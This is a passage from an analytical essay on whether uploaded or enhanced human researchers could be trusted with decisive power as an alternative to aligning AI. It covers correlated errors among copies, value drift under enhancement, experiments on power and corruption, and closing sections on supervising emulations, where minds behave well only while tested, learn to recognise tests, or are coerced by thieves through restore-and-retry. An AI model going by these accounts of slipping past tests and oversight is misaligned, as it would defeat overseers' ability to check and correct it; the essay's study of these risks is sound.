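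Human reviewers do better in this respect, but they still fall well short of one in ten billion. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), had 27 students at two universities write the same anti-missile program without discussing it. In a million tests, nearly all the programs were extremely reliable, but several failed on the same test far more often than independence would predict, and on some tests eight failed together. Some parts of the problem were hard for everybody. Kohli estimates that ten human judges are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, though the estimate treats people as interchangeable. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that three AI models' forecasting errors correlated at 0.77, and gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. At 0.2, the middle of that range, ten people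 would be worth 3.6 independent ones, about three times what the colleagues would get from ten copies of the researcher in the example.

### Her values or her singleness

These problems can arise even if every copy is as good a person as the researcher was. Ten thousand different biological humans, each as trustworthy as she is, would together miss fewer flaws than the copies do, and some would object if the others began to behave badly. Careless people might still be promoted, but nobody could produce more of the most careless ones until they made up half the staff, because raising one adult takes about twenty years. Her colleagues' trust in her always relied partly on there being only one of her, among people who were not like her.

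The superorganism is the hardest case for the view that copying can make a person dangerous without changing her character, because its members must be willing to die for the group. But the colleagues of the person who was copied would hardly have called that willingness a fault in her. People admire self-sacrifice in someone who can do it only once, for friends who might tell her that the cause is wrong. The same willingness would make ten thousand copies of her an obedient army if they had only each other to consult, even if her character hadn't changed.

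Ordinarily each person exists only once, which keeps the members of a group different from one another and prevents employers from multiplying the most profitable worker. Copying removes both protections, and a remedy for one loss may not help with the other. Emulating a thousand different people would restore much of the variety, so their errors would overlap less and a bad plan would meet more resistance. But owners could still copy whichever of the thousand was most profitable, and with more kinds of people to choose from, they would be more likely to find someone who worked fast and didn't ask questions. A strict limit on copies would prevent that, but the project would then have far fewer researchers, and the purpose of copying was to get more of them.

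## Emulated people who are modified or made smarter

If running thousands of copies of the researcher is too dangerous, her colleagues could try to enhance one instead. Enhancement is any change meant to make a person or an emulation more intelligent or capable, and the alignment pessimists' plan depends on it. Unlike copying her or speeding her up, enhancing her changes the brain that gave her colleagues their reasons to trust her.

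Engineers would like to make an emulated person more capable without changing her values, and whether they can depends on what they modify. They could give her more resources, such as a larger memory or faster recall. They could adjust a setting that acts across her whole brain, which might control her mood or motivation. They could also retrain her, altering her connections in whatever way raises her score on some measure of performance.

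### Memory, mood and test scores

Extra memory looks like the easiest enhancement to add without changing a person's values. In the 2013 argument about whether an uploaded altruist would stay altruistic, one participant doubted that anyone could cleanly separate a human's intelligence from her values, but thought a bigger short-term memory might be an exception. A person with this change could hold more of a proof in her head at once and would presumably still like the same people. There is also an evolutionary argument that enlarging every part of the brain in the same proportion should be fairly safe. Evolution had to economise on neurons, so our not having more of them doesn't suggest that more would be harmful.

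A better memory could change how an emulated person treats others, even if her drives stayed the same. Much forgiveness is probably just forgetting. An emulation who could replay every meeting word for word would remember each time a colleague took credit for her work as clearly as on the day it happened.

Mood and motivation are much harder to separate from values, because changing what a person feels like doing also changes what she pursues. The best evidence comes from the treatment of Parkinson's disease, which kills brain cells that make dopamine, a chemical involved in both movement and reward. Many patients take dopamine agonists, drugs that imitate dopamine. Weintraub and colleagues (2010) checked 3,090 patients in the United States and Canada for four impulse-control disorders: problem gambling, compulsive buying, compulsive sexual behaviour and binge eating. They found at least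 one of these in 17.1% of patients taking an agonist and 6.9% of those not taking one.

The study compared different patients at one time, not the same patients before and after, and doctors don't prescribe agonists at random. Younger patients, for example, were more likely to have the disorders and are also more likely to get the drugs. So the drugs may not explain the whole gap, but they very likely explain some of it, because these disorders often subside when doctors reduce the dose. Most people on the drugs had no such disorder. But everyone took them to move better, and nobody was trying to change what the patients wanted.

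Applying this to an emulation is an inference. She doesn't have Parkinson's disease, and engineers might be able to adjust one circuit, whereas a pill reaches the whole brain. But if they turn up a setting everywhere at once, they are doing roughly what the pill does. The result may also be harder to spot than gambling, which shows up in a bank account. One person who tried an antidepressant reported online that it greatly improved their energy and mood, but also made them prone to pointless arguments. They thought a less introspective person wouldn't have noticed the stubbornness.

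Retraining is the most worrying modification. The engineers would give the emulation tests, try many small changes to the strengths of her synapses, and keep the changes that raised her score. As with the training of AI systems, a test of reasoning doesn't show whether a change has affected her honesty. Selecting for high scores could even favour changes that make her less honest. Suppose 5% of the possible changes weaken a scruple, and these raise her score by half a standard deviation more on average than other changes do, because she worries less and guesses more boldly. If scores follow a bell curve and the engineers keep the best 1% of changes, about 15% of those they keep will weaken the scruple.

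Byrnes's account of the brain, in which innate drives come from the Steering Subsystem, adds another difficulty. If the engineers deliver the test reward through that subsystem, they will probably give her a strong new desire to do well on tests. If they bypass it and rewrite her synapses directly, her innate drives won't influence which changes survive.

### Would an enhanced stranger be good?

This kind of retraining came up in a debate about AI. Willison (2026) reported in *Claude's new constitution* that the AI company Anthropic had published a long document describing the values it trains into its Claude models. In an online discussion of the document, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, said Anthropic's plan had approximately no chance of producing an AI that would steer humanity towards a glorious future. Another participant asked whether he would say the same of a random human who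 was uploaded and then trained with a lot of random reinforcement-learning tricks to raise the upload's measured IQ and working memory.

He said uploading would be an enormous step towards giving a powerful mind the right values, and he expected the outcome to be pretty great if whoever did it chose a reasonable path to higher intelligence. He conceded that human preferences are even harder to inspect and steer than Claude's. But humans start with human preferences, and he thinks that "if you upgrade a human, that part gets preserved."

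The condition that the path be reasonable matters a great deal. Habryka was asked about a stranger made smarter by random tricks, but his own example was himself, getting smarter conservatively and taking time to reflect. Random tricks are presumably not a reasonable path, so he left the case he was asked about mostly open. His claim that upgrading preserves preferences is plausible for added memory and doubtful for changes to motivation, and for retraining it is the point in dispute. He also said that an alien species accelerated by extreme natural selection and selective enlargement of its brain regions would not produce a good future. He explained this by how alien the species was to begin with, but a human who went through the same process might not stay close to where she began either.

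The participants in the 2013 argument were much less hopeful. One expected that if their intelligence doubled overnight, by any method, their values would be radically different within a few hours. If it increased tenfold, their present self would not be able to comprehend their new values. Another agreed, and was reasonably certain that the new values would not include altruism towards ordinary humans, since people neither love nor hate individual insects. The first participant thought this claim was too strong. If the new values are incomprehensible, the enhanced mind might switch itself off, or might value unenhanced humans above everything else in the universe. A person who remembered having been an insect would also probably care more about insects.

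Neither side has evidence about a change this large. They are also imagining different changes, since the 2013 participants had an overnight jump in mind. Habryka doesn't need her values to stay the same. He wants a mind to reach, while transforming itself, the conclusions humans would reach after thinking about good and bad for millennia. By that standard, her values could change enormously, provided they changed as a thoughtful person's would. I suspect many people would accept this standard for themselves. But it is of little use to her colleagues, who can't easily tell whether she reached a conclusion through wisdom or because of an engineering mistake.

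### Small steps that she can undo

If sudden enhancement is too risky, gradual enhancement is the obvious alternative. The argument for it goes:

1. Engineers can divide a large enhancement into edits so small that the emulation is recognisably herself after each one.
2. After each edit, she and a saved earlier version can examine the result and undo it if they dislike it.
3. So each version of her has the approval of the version before.
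4. So anyone who trusted the first version can trust the last.

A commenter on *Aligning Superintelligent Humans*, an essay about enhancing people with brain implants, suggests that an upload could add or replace small parts of herself one at a time, leaving behind an earlier version with the power to reverse each change. This works much better if the new version stays honest with the old one. A much older version could also advise the one judging the change. The commenter doubts that any formula for self-improvement preserves a person's character, and thinks the upload would have to work out at each stage how to judge the next.

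The essay itself is more optimistic. It argues that people can observe and guide their own values far better than AI developers can guide an AI's, and that improving introspection along with intelligence would make those values more stable. Some of its examples suggest otherwise. A depressed person may badly want to enjoy the things she used to enjoy but be unable to. Another patient, whose brain electrode hit an erotic circuit, kept pressing the button and neglected her obligations even though she knew what was happening. Such changes are at least easy to notice. The essay's greater concern is changes that leave a mind fully capable, such as having less empathy for people outside one's own group.

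Undetected damage adds up quickly. If each edit to an emulated person has a 1% chance of harming her values without anyone noticing, the chance that they are intact after 100 edits is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. Smaller edits help only if they are easier to check, since 200 edits with half the risk each leave her with the same 37% chance. For a 90% chance that her values are intact after 100 edits, the risk from each would have to be about one in 950.

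That calculation is optimistic because it assumes the emulation's judgement stays equally good throughout. Suppose the 1% risk arises because 10% of proposed edits are harmful and she catches nine in ten of those. If, after accepting one harmful edit, she catches only half of later harmful edits, the risk rises to 5% per edit. Her chance of avoiding all damage is still 37%, but if she is damaged at all, she will have accepted an average of 3.9 harmful edits by the end, compared with 1.6 if her judgement had stayed sound.

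In 2009, Yudkowsky, who now wants humanity to augment itself, gave a reason to expect the risk to rise even with a perfect judge. Each part of the brain evolved to work with the other parts as they are, so every edit takes the brain further from the conditions in which anyone knows it works. He cited Williams syndrome, a genetic condition that makes people extremely sociable and leaves them, as children, without the normal fear of strangers. On the explanation he favoured, signals from their frontal cortex prevail more often because other regions have shrunk, not because the frontal cortex is enlarged. If this is right, changing only the relative strength of two regions can change how someone treats strangers.

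Some invented numbers illustrate his worry. If the risk rises steadily from 0.02% for the first edit to 2% for the hundredth, the overall chance of success is still about 36%. But the chance that the first 50 edits all go well is 77%, compared with only 47% for the next 50. A team that had made 50 edits without trouble would think it had reason to be confident just as the work became more dangerous.

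Readers of Yudkowsky's argument replied that brains are more robust than he suggested, and that people sometimes recover remarkably well from severe injuries. A brain given time to adapt between small changes might do better than expected from the numbers. His other warning is harder to answer. Some kinds of madness might take a while to appear, and an emulated person might not notice her goals shifting a little at a time.

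The step from premise 3 to the conclusion fails for a similar reason. If each edit reduces her concern for other people by half a percent, no version will see much difference from the one before, but after 100 edits she will have lost 39% of it. The version from the first morning might be appalled if she were shown the result all at once.

So it would be better to let the unedited first version judge every later one. Edits can't have damaged her judgment, and she would catch slow changes that her successors missed. But she is also the least intelligent of them, and would eventually have to take the later versions' word for things, as ordinary researchers would with an uploaded genius. Also, if a fault from the twelfth edit is found after the sixtieth, removing it means giving up 48 later edits and probably everything the later version learned in the meantime. The later version may not want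 that, which would give her a motive to hide the fault.

A value could also survive every edit and still lead to terrible outcomes. The commenter who described the cautious procedure worries that kindness without a specific commitment to existing people could lead a much more capable mind to conclude that other beings would make better use of those people's resources. Someone replied that killing people isn't kind, which is true, but clever people have talked themselves into worse. The commenter would look for someone who has kept promises at great personal sacrifice and with no expectation of reward. Her colleagues could at least check that record, but they would be asking her to keep a promise to people far less capable than she had become. The commenter notes that even couples who stay in love through great changes usually have the advantage of growing together.

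### Changing genes instead of software

Biological enhancement would raise some of the same problems much more slowly. In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), tsvibt argues that human intelligence amplification would reduce the danger from AI, partly on the basis of a reversal test. Hardly anyone thinks that making people less intelligent would make humanity safer, and it would be an odd coincidence if today's level were exactly the safest, so more intelligence would probably help. As tsvibt admits, this isn't a proof. Another argument in the essay is that societies usually control dangerous people because a moral majority regulates them, so an enhancement available to everyone should strengthen the majority as well as the people it needs to restrain.

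*HIA and X-risk part 2*, which collects the opposing arguments, answers the reversal test by arguing that institutions have adapted to people as they are now, which may make the present level of intelligence the safest. The point about the majority is sound, but it doesn't support enhancing a single emulation, because she would have no equally enhanced majority around her.

The sequel describes several dangers that apply to both kinds of enhancement. IQ is fairly easy to measure and therefore to raise, but wisdom is not. The sequel compares raising IQ without wisdom to suddenly giving a three-year-old an adult's strength without an adult's self-control. Society would also have no experience with people this intelligent, so others would be worse at giving them good values, supporting them, or noticing when they were lying. The enhanced people might also become overconfident because they were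 the cleverest people around.

More intelligence could increase the danger even if it left everyone's values unchanged. AI developers can run many experiments and divide the work among many people. Alignment research offers less to test and depends more on patience and on finding flaws in one's own ideas, which IQ tests don't measure. So more intelligence might speed up AI development more than alignment research. One commenter on the sequel noted that millions of people have IQs above 145 and almost none of them work on AI risk, and took this as evidence that strategic judgment improves little with intelligence. The argument works only if those people are wrong to work on other things, but it should trouble anyone who shares the pessimists' view of the danger.

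Biological enhancement is also slow, which removes other dangers. A genetically enhanced child spends about twenty years growing up among people who can see how she is turning out. Her innate drives and her upbringing develop together with the altered brain, whereas an edit to an emulation changes an adult who has already developed. Other people, rather than the child herself, choose the next edit, and if they wait for her to grow up, they can see what the last one did. If scientists combine only gene variants that ordinary people already carry, each variant has at least been tried in somebody, though the combination may be new.

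An emulation running at 1,000 times human speed might try each edit for a week of subjective time before accepting it. Each trial would take ten minutes, so she could accept 100 edits in 17 hours. This might feel to her like almost two years of patient work, but less than a day would have passed for her colleagues. Any form of madness that takes more than a subjective week to show could go undetected in every trial.

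But genetic enhancement lacks two of the protections in the stepwise argument. Nobody can restore a child to the state she was in before the edit, and she can't approve it, because her parents have to decide before she exists.

Genetic enhancement may also come too late to help. A commenter on *New cause area human intelligence amplification* estimates that an enhanced person born today would take 20 to 25 years to become an active researcher. *FAQ Isn't AGI coming too soon for reprogenetics to help* reports a very common objection, that a general AI able to take over the world will probably arrive within a decade or two. A commenter on the sequel guesses that even gains of 20 to 30 IQ points are about fifty years away, because a first, lightly modified generation would have to grow up without serious problems before anyone tried more. A reply suggests that $200 million to $1 billion might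 make strong genetic enhancement technically possible in five or ten years, but the children would still have to grow up after that.

Brain implants might be much quicker. They would alter people who are already adults, and the next upgrade could follow within weeks, so most of the protection that comes from slow change would be lost even though the users would still have bodies.

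## What an emulated person would do with great power

In twenty years, the researcher's colleagues never caught her cheating, bullying anyone or taking credit for other people's work. But other people could have stopped her throughout, whereas nobody could stop her emulation if it held decisive power. Her record therefore can't show whether the emulation would behave well, since she may have done so only because she had to.

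### Safe while others can resist

In an online discussion of MIRI's strategy, someone asked whether people worried about AI should put more effort into uploading. A critic objected to assuming that uploading would be safe. The critic argued that individual people pose little danger to humanity only because none of them is vastly more powerful than the rest, and that an upload enhanced to superintelligence would be the first human with that much power.

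The critic thought that even the nicest person, given superhuman abilities and millions of subjective years, could wipe everyone out by accident, perhaps through a physics experiment with an unexpected result. Or she might grow bored with people who seemed to her to say one word a week, and decide that it was best to merge everyone into a hive mind. If a word takes 0.4 seconds to say, she would be running at about 1.5 million times human speed and would live a million years in eight months. Her values might drift over that much time, but the accidents could happen even if they didn't.

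A defender of uploading replied that greater ability should also reduce mistakes, since a far more intelligent and rational mind would be better at spotting risks and guarding against them. The critic answered that humans are known for making mistakes, and doubted that anyone could hold the power to rearrange solar systems for millions of years without making a catastrophic mistake.

Their disagreement depends largely on how fast the risk falls. If the chance of catastrophe stays at one in a million per subjective year, humanity has a 37% chance of surviving a million such years. If it starts at one in a thousand but halves every century as she learns, humanity has an 87% chance of never suffering a catastrophe. So the defender's argument works only if the danger keeps shrinking. That is plausible for things she has done many times, but less so if she keeps gaining new powers, because each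 brings mistakes that nobody has had a chance to learn from.

The reply also addresses accidents better than deliberate choices. The hive mind would not be a mistake by her own standards, and extra ability would help her build it. The defender expected her to be better at moral reflection too, but doubted that there is any moral truth to discover. If there is none, two people could reflect equally well and still disagree about the hive mind, and the one with decisive power would get her way.

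Both the defender and the critic thought uploads would be safer than superintelligent AI built with present methods, though the critic expected uploads to give humanity perhaps only a few more years. The defender said anyone so pessimistic about enhanced people should see no hope in a temporary pause on AI either. The critic agreed, and wanted the pause to last indefinitely, or at least until the whole world accepted the remaining risk. The discussion also produced a compromise, which was to upload many people with varied values and enhance them all slowly, so that none got far ahead. This would keep a balance of power among the uploads but do much less for people with bodies, who would fall behind all the uploads.

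### People are not aligned with one another

In *3. Uploading*, Roger Dearnaley rejects the idea that uploads must be aligned with human values because they have human values. Someone who wants to be safe, rich and admired has human desires, but he wants these things for himself, and two people who want the same throne are enemies because they want the same thing. Dearnaley gives the example of Stalin, who was human and a disaster for the people he ruled. Caring about other people's desires is different, and he says it is unusual enough among humans to have its own name, love. He adds that people would not have created locks or police if they were aligned with one another.

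The researcher's standard for an aligned mind is that it has no selfish desires and wants to survive only to keep helping. Even devoted parents don't meet that standard. His colleagues might accept a lower one, since someone who kept an enormous fortune and left everyone else free and safe would be unjust but not catastrophic.

Even this hope has little support from history. Dearnaley points out that hardly any autocrats have served their citizens well. He allows that autocrats may be a biased sample, and they surely are, because most wanted power badly enough to fight for it. He also thinks they rarely retire, because they have made too many enemies to do so safely. An emulation given power by her colleagues would start without those enemies, though she might soon make some.

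Dearnaley concludes that uploading is more dangerous than AI, and that people who see it as the solution to alignment have things backwards. He expects uploads to compete to enhance themselves. Someone who had reached an IQ of 1,000 would be helpless against a person with Stalin's morals who had reached 10,000. He sees only one practical remedy, a legal system run by an aligned AI at least twice as intelligent as the cleverest upload. Alignment pessimists can't rely on that remedy, because they want uploads to work out how to build such an AI.

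Dearnaley's proposal for sharing out votes is easier to separate from that remedy. An upload would inherit the vote and legal rights of the person it came from, and would have to share them with any copies and with the original person, if she survived the scan. Ten thousand copies of the researcher would have one vote between them. This would stop people from winning elections by copying themselves, but it would not stop an upload with superhuman powers of persuasion, which he also fears, from swaying other people's votes.

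A commenter doubted that people's sense of fairness would secure even this much, since for long periods of history most people were slaves or nearly powerless. Dearnaley replied that advanced technology makes oppression harder to sustain, because a few angry people with technical skill can do enormous damage. The commenter liked this explanation but wondered whether it applied to uploads, since somebody could switch off the troublemakers or copy them less often. An upload with decisive power would also lack this reason to share it, because nobody could hurt them.

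### Why she might share anyway

Habryka expected a carefully enhanced upload to produce a great future, and gave several reasons when another participant pressed him. But he guessed that another social animal, such as a dolphin or chimpanzee, would do badly if enhanced, though he was only about 75% confident that people would be unhappy with the world it made.

One of his reasons is that people have good grounds to share the future with those who might have been uploaded in their place. Suppose there are 100 equally likely candidates, and each values a share of the future at the square root of its size, so a share four times as large is worth only twice as much. A 1% chance of getting everything is worth 0.01 to each candidate, while a guaranteed hundredth is worth √0.01, or 0.1. Before anyone is picked, agreeing to share is ten times better for every candidate. Once the project has picked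 the researcher, though, keeping everything is worth 1 to her and sharing is still worth only 0.1.

At that point the agreement holds only if she keeps promises that nobody can enforce, or if those who picked her correctly predicted that she would. In practice she may never have made such a promise. The agreement also leaves out nearly everybody, because few people were ever candidates. And if the project always meant to choose its best researcher, and she knew she was the best, she had no risk to insure against.

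Habryka thinks considerations like these also left humans with deep instincts for justice and fairness, which have a decent chance of extending to other people in a good way. This reason holds up better if an emulation no longer needs other people, because an instinct can outlast its usefulness. For example, travellers tip in restaurants they will never visit again. But fairness doesn't always mean equal shares. Many people think it is fair to reward work, and an emulation who had worked for a thousand years while her colleagues worked for one might sincerely believe that nearly everything belonged to her.

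He also blames scarcity for much of the bad in history. He thinks most people choose to live good and happy lives and look after their families, and that in a world of plenty they would have less reason to harm anyone. Dearnaley anticipates a version of this argument, in which virtual dictators are harmless because they can have all the virtual palaces and servants they like. He rejects it because people also want security, admiration and the ability to make others behave as they think right, and some of these things stay scarce however rich everyone becomes. Abundance therefore weakens the motive to steal but not the motive to dominate, since nobody can have the final say over other people's lives without taking it from them.

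Lastly, Habryka said that his community and civilisation had entrusted him with resources to use wisely, so in his work on AI risk he tries to act for humanity's values and not just his own. The researcher might feel the same towards colleagues who had trusted her with everything, and people can stay grateful to those they no longer depend on. But Habryka's supporters can withdraw their support, so his conduct can't show how someone would behave if their supporters couldn't do that.

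### What people do with a little power

Researchers can test whether people stay fair when they don't depend on others by putting them in charge of people who cannot retaliate. Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues did this with real money in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015). In their first experiment, they recruited 478 business students in Switzerland and randomly made 162 of them leaders. The rest were followers, who sat in the same room and had no say. Everyone played anonymously.

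A leader with one follower could accept the default payments of 220 points for herself and 190 for the follower. She could also give up 10 points so that the follower gained 20, or take 50 more points and reduce the follower's payment by 60. Some leaders had three followers, who divided the loss among them. Some leaders had a fourth option, which gave the leader 150 extra points and reduced the followers' combined payment by 180. The last column gives the estimated probability that a leader took extra points at the followers' expense.

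| Followers | Options | Most the leader could gain | Resulting loss per follower | Leaders who took extra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 50 | 60 | 39% |
| 3 | 3 | 50 | 20 | 61% |
| 1 | 4 | 150 | 180 | 59% |
| 3 | 4 | 150 | 60 | 78% |

In all four groups, followers could not stop their leader, so leaders had no punishment to fear. About three in five of the leaders with the least power still treated a stranger decently, which is better evidence for human fairness than the researcher's whole career. Only about one in five of the leaders with the most power did so.

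Bendahan and colleagues conclude that power corrupts. But giving leaders more power, as they define it, also changed the temptation. The fourth option tripled the most a leader could gain, and with three followers, each lost less. Some leaders may have minded taking 60 points from one person more than taking 20 from each of three. If so, decisive power would bring an extreme version of the same temptation, because taking a billion dollars from all of humanity would cost each person only about 12 cents.

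The second experiment added a standard of conduct. Before the students knew who would lead, they said what a responsible leader should do. Only about 3% endorsed taking extra at a follower's expense, and the experimenters told everyone the result. The 168 leaders then made fifteen decisions in three stages. All began with one follower. In the second stage, 72 of them gained two more followers, and in the third they also gained the very selfish option.

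Among leaders who had not themselves endorsed taking extra, 44 of the 94 with less power never took extra in the last two stages, compared with 13 of the 67 with more power. Selfish choices increased only among leaders whose power grew. Their estimated probability of choosing selfishly in all five rounds of a stage rose from 20% to 25% and then 39%, while the other leaders' stayed between 13% and 15%.

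Several weeks earlier, the students had taken a personality test that included a measure of honesty. The more honest ones made fewer selfish choices at first, but Bendahan and colleagues found no sign that honesty protected them as their power increased. With 168 leaders, they could have missed a modest effect. Even so, the result casts doubt on any plan to choose an honest person and then give her more and more power.

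Selfish choices grew fastest among leaders with both more power and more testosterone. An emulation has no glands, so engineers would have to choose the level of any simulated hormones. If this finding holds up, they might be setting part of the emulation's response to power without realising it.

### Feeling powerful and having power

Many other psychologists have reported that power makes people selfish, reckless or blind to other points of view, but much of that research gave participants no actual power. *The problem of demand effects in power studies* (Khademi, Schmid Mast and colleagues, 2021) cites a review of 399 experiments in which more than half of the methods used prompts designed to make people feel powerful. Most commonly, participants wrote about a time when they had power over someone.

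Results from such prompts have replicated poorly. In a 2006 experiment, 42 students wrote about having or lacking power and then read about a sarcastic email. Those who had written about having power were more likely to assume that the recipient would notice the sarcasm, even though the students knew the background and the recipient didn't. The difference was 0.77 standard deviations. When Ebersole and colleagues (2016) repeated the experiment with 2,969 people, the difference was 0.03, which they could not distinguish from zero. Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk (2017), in *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1*, repeated another experiment from the 2006 paper and got mixed results that were also compatible with no effect.

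A related claim was that standing in a powerful pose changes people's hormones and makes them take more risks. The Psychologist reports that researchers repeated the original study with 200 people instead of 42. Those who held the poses said they felt more powerful, but their hormones and their willingness to make risky bets did not change.

*Does the Sense of Power Influence Reputational Concern?* comes closest to the researcher's case, because someone with decisive power could safely ignore what others think of her. In two of the three studies it describes, the prompts changed neither how much people cared about their reputations nor how powerful they felt, so those two studies can't show whether power makes people care less about their reputations.

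In *Ease of Retrieval Moderates the Effects of Power*, Lammers, Dubois and colleagues (2017) defend the method of asking people to recall a time when they were in charge, arguing that its effects depend on how easily the memory comes to mind. They may be right, but the method relies on remembered power, whereas an emulation that controlled everything would actually have power.

Khademi and colleagues compared prompts with real control in an online experiment with 1,632 people. Those with real control distributed lottery tickets among five others but could not keep any. More participants guessed the study's purpose when they received prompts, and people who know what a researcher expects may behave accordingly. Power slightly increased the risks people said they would take, but had no significant effect on their choices when the consequences were real. This doesn't contradict the Swiss experiments,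 since a person who can't keep any tickets has little reason to be unfair. But it does mean that evidence that power corrupts should come from studies like the Swiss ones and not from most of the prompts.

### From a few dollars to everything

Leaders in the second Swiss experiment earned $59 on average, and the world's annual output is more than a trillion times that. Extrapolating that far is guesswork, and it is unclear even whether people with far more power would behave better or worse than the students did. Greater power offers larger rewards, but it can also do far more harm, and most people who would take a few dollars from an anonymous classmate would not starve her. Someone with decisive power could also cure diseases or end wars, which the students could not, and might find that more satisfying than owning things.

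Other differences make decisive power look worse. The leaders went back to being ordinary students within hours, so they had good reason to keep thinking of themselves as their followers' equals. They also could not lose their positions, so the experiments leave out the fear of being overthrown, which has driven many rulers to their worst acts. An emulation whose power was beyond challenge might be free of that fear. But she would first have to pass through a stage when rivals could still stop her, and she might do terrible things to reach safety.

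She would also have to stay fair for as long as she held power. The experiments show that some people behave well without supervision for a few minutes or hours, in a society that will supervise them again. They can't show how many would still behave well if that society could never regain control.

### Who would want to go first

Habryka and Wyeth each argued that uploads would behave well, partly by imagining how they themselves would behave as uploads. But the first emulated person to gain decisive power might be nothing like either of them. In politics it is hard to tell whether power corrupts people or corrupt people seek power, which is why Bendahan and colleagues appointed their leaders at random. With emulations, corrupt people could compete to be scanned, and taking control could then corrupt the winner further.

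In *The dark path to eternal life*, Laakasuo, Repo and colleagues (2021) surveyed 1,007 English-speaking adults, who read a story about a scientist who uploads himself and said whether they approved. Approval correlated at 0.18 with Machiavellianism, a tendency to manipulate others in a calculating way for one's own benefit. The researchers had planned to test for a link with psychopathy, but it was weak and unreliable. They found the more robust link with Machiavellianism in an exploratory analysis. Approving of someone else's upload also doesn't necessarily mean wanting to be uploaded oneself.

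A correlation of 0.18 is small, but it could matter if only the most eager people were uploaded first. Suppose eagerness to be uploaded had the same correlation with Machiavellianism, both followed bell curves, and a project accepted the most eager 1% of the population. The most Machiavellian 2% of the population would then make up about 5.5% of those accepted. Most of the volunteers would still be fairly ordinary, but one bad choice might be enough for the project to lose control.

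Approval of uploading had a stronger correlation, 0.26, with willingness to harm one person to save several. Laakasuo and colleagues suggest that some manipulative people may use such reasoning as a cover. People who sincerely reason this way could be dangerous too, since someone with decisive power would constantly face cases where a few people stood in the way of a large benefit. Dearnaley worries that even a very moral person could become an autocrat who micromanages everyone else.

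Choosing people by lottery would remove the bias towards the eager, but it would not guarantee good character. If 3% of people are psychopaths, consistent with Dearnaley's "few percent", a random group of 50 would have a 78% chance of including at least one. The other 49 could probably restrain him if they all gained power at the same rate, but they might not be able to if he enhanced himself faster. Choosing a single person lowers the chance of including a psychopath to 3%, but leaves nobody to restrain that person if the choice is bad.

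Another participant in Habryka's discussion ranked a very careful humanity as the best candidate for unlimited self-improvement, followed by the most careful individual, a random philosophy professor and a random human. The participant thought even the best individual might go somewhat crazy or make major mistakes, and hoped that such a person would quickly find a way to restore real power-sharing with everyone else. The researcher's colleagues could look for evidence that she is willing to share power, such as whether she had ever handed over a project she could have kept. But people who give up power readily may not compete for the first scan, so the colleagues might have to approach someone who never applied.

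## Testing and supervising emulated people

Before a researcher is emulated, her colleagues know her only from situations she happened to encounter. Afterwards, they can create situations to test her. Whoever runs the hardware can also replace the limits her body imposed. They can pause her, set her speed, restore her from a saved state, and run repeated trials from that state.

Pausing an emulated person gives supervisors time to think, but they learn nothing about her from the pause, and it helps only if they are already suspicious. Running her slowly lets them keep up with her work but gives up most of the benefit of speed. Salamon imagines a project with a four-year lead over its rivals, the lead she says the United States had with the atomic bomb. That lead would give emulated people 4,000 years to design safety measures at 1,000 times human speed, but only eight years at twice human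 speed.

Restoring an emulated person to an earlier state undoes changes in her, but not what she did in the meantime. If she sent someone a dangerous design on Tuesday, restoring Monday's version of her won't get it back.

### Trials she cannot remember

Shulman expects owners to establish their emulations' loyalties through exhaustive psychological tests, staged situations and direct observation of the software. Supervisors could start a researcher's emulation from the same saved state a thousand times and offer her a chance to falsify a result each time, varying the reward and the odds of getting caught. She wouldn't remember the earlier trials, whereas a living researcher who learned of one test could be on guard for the next. Her working copies would start from the same saved state, so supervisors would be testing the same mind they planned to use.

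If she behaves well in all thousand trials, they can be 95% confident that she would misbehave in fewer than about 0.3% of similar situations. That rate still allows up to 3,000 lapses if her copies face a million such situations, and the trials don't show how she would behave in other kinds of situations.

Good conduct may also reveal little about an emulation's aims if the emulation suspects a test. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, compare a mind under test to a prisoner, who can have excellent reasons to obey the rules without sharing the prison's aims. They imagine a company that deals with this by often tricking its emulation, Emma, into believing she has escaped into the real world. The company then gives her apparent chances to copy herself, change her own goals or exterminate her enemies.

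A false escape comes closer to testing how an emulation would use decisive power than any psychology experiment that gives students a few dollars. Supervisors could even let the researcher's emulation rule a simulated world for a century, which would take about five weeks at 1,000 times human speed. But they would have to fill that world with convincing subjects, who might need to be people themselves. The simulation would also have to fool her, which would be hard because she spent twenty years in alignment research and knows how her colleagues would test her.

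Repeating the test may not solve this problem. Suppose there is a 5% chance that she has a hidden flaw, and that a false escape fools a flawed emulation only 10% of the time. If the trials are independent, twenty clean results reduce the chance of a flaw from 5% to 0.6%. But every trial tests the same woman, so the 10% may instead be the chance that she is the sort of person who would ever believe in such an escape. In that case, the first clean result reduces the chance of a flaw to 4.5%, and further clean results don't reduce it any more.

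When Emma makes a bad choice, her makers erase her memory, adjust her brain and test her again, which makes the later results harder to interpret. Suppose that, out of 1,000 adjusted versions, 20 have lost the fault and 10 have kept it but become better at recognising tests. All 30 pass, but those 10 are still dangerous, and more tests of the same kind won't identify them.

Supervisors might be able to use an emulated person's brain activity to detect when she is lying. They could ask her to lie in some trials and tell the truth in others, and record how the activity differs. However, lying on request may not look much like lying to save her life. Engineers who had built her without understanding how her brain works would also have only a rough idea of what they were recording.

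### Thieves and owners

Anyone who steals a copy of her can use the same methods. *Sims and Vulnerability* (Chomanski, 2022) quotes a warning from *Ethics of brain emulations* (Sandberg, 2014) that anybody with access to the computer could erase or change an emulation, and that illicit copying might go unnoticed. Her colleagues could be right to trust the emulation in their office while a thief ran ten thousand copies of her elsewhere.

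The thief would need her cooperation. Torture would probably work, as Wyeth conceded in *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, but persistence alone might be enough. Suppose she is reliable enough to refuse 999 out of 1,000 approaches. After each refusal, the thief restores her to her earlier state and tries a different approach. There is a 63% chance that at least one attempt works within 1,000 tries, and a 99.3% chance within 5,000. She never learns to be on her guard because she doesn't remember the earlier attempts. If the interrogator is also software and both run at 1,000 times human speed, 5,000 one-hour conversations take five hours.

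Shulman expects the incentive to pirate emulations to be greater than it has been for any software, because emulated labour would make up a much larger share of business costs than software does today. An emulated alignment researcher who was stolen would also know her project's secrets, and her colleagues would probably believe a message from her.

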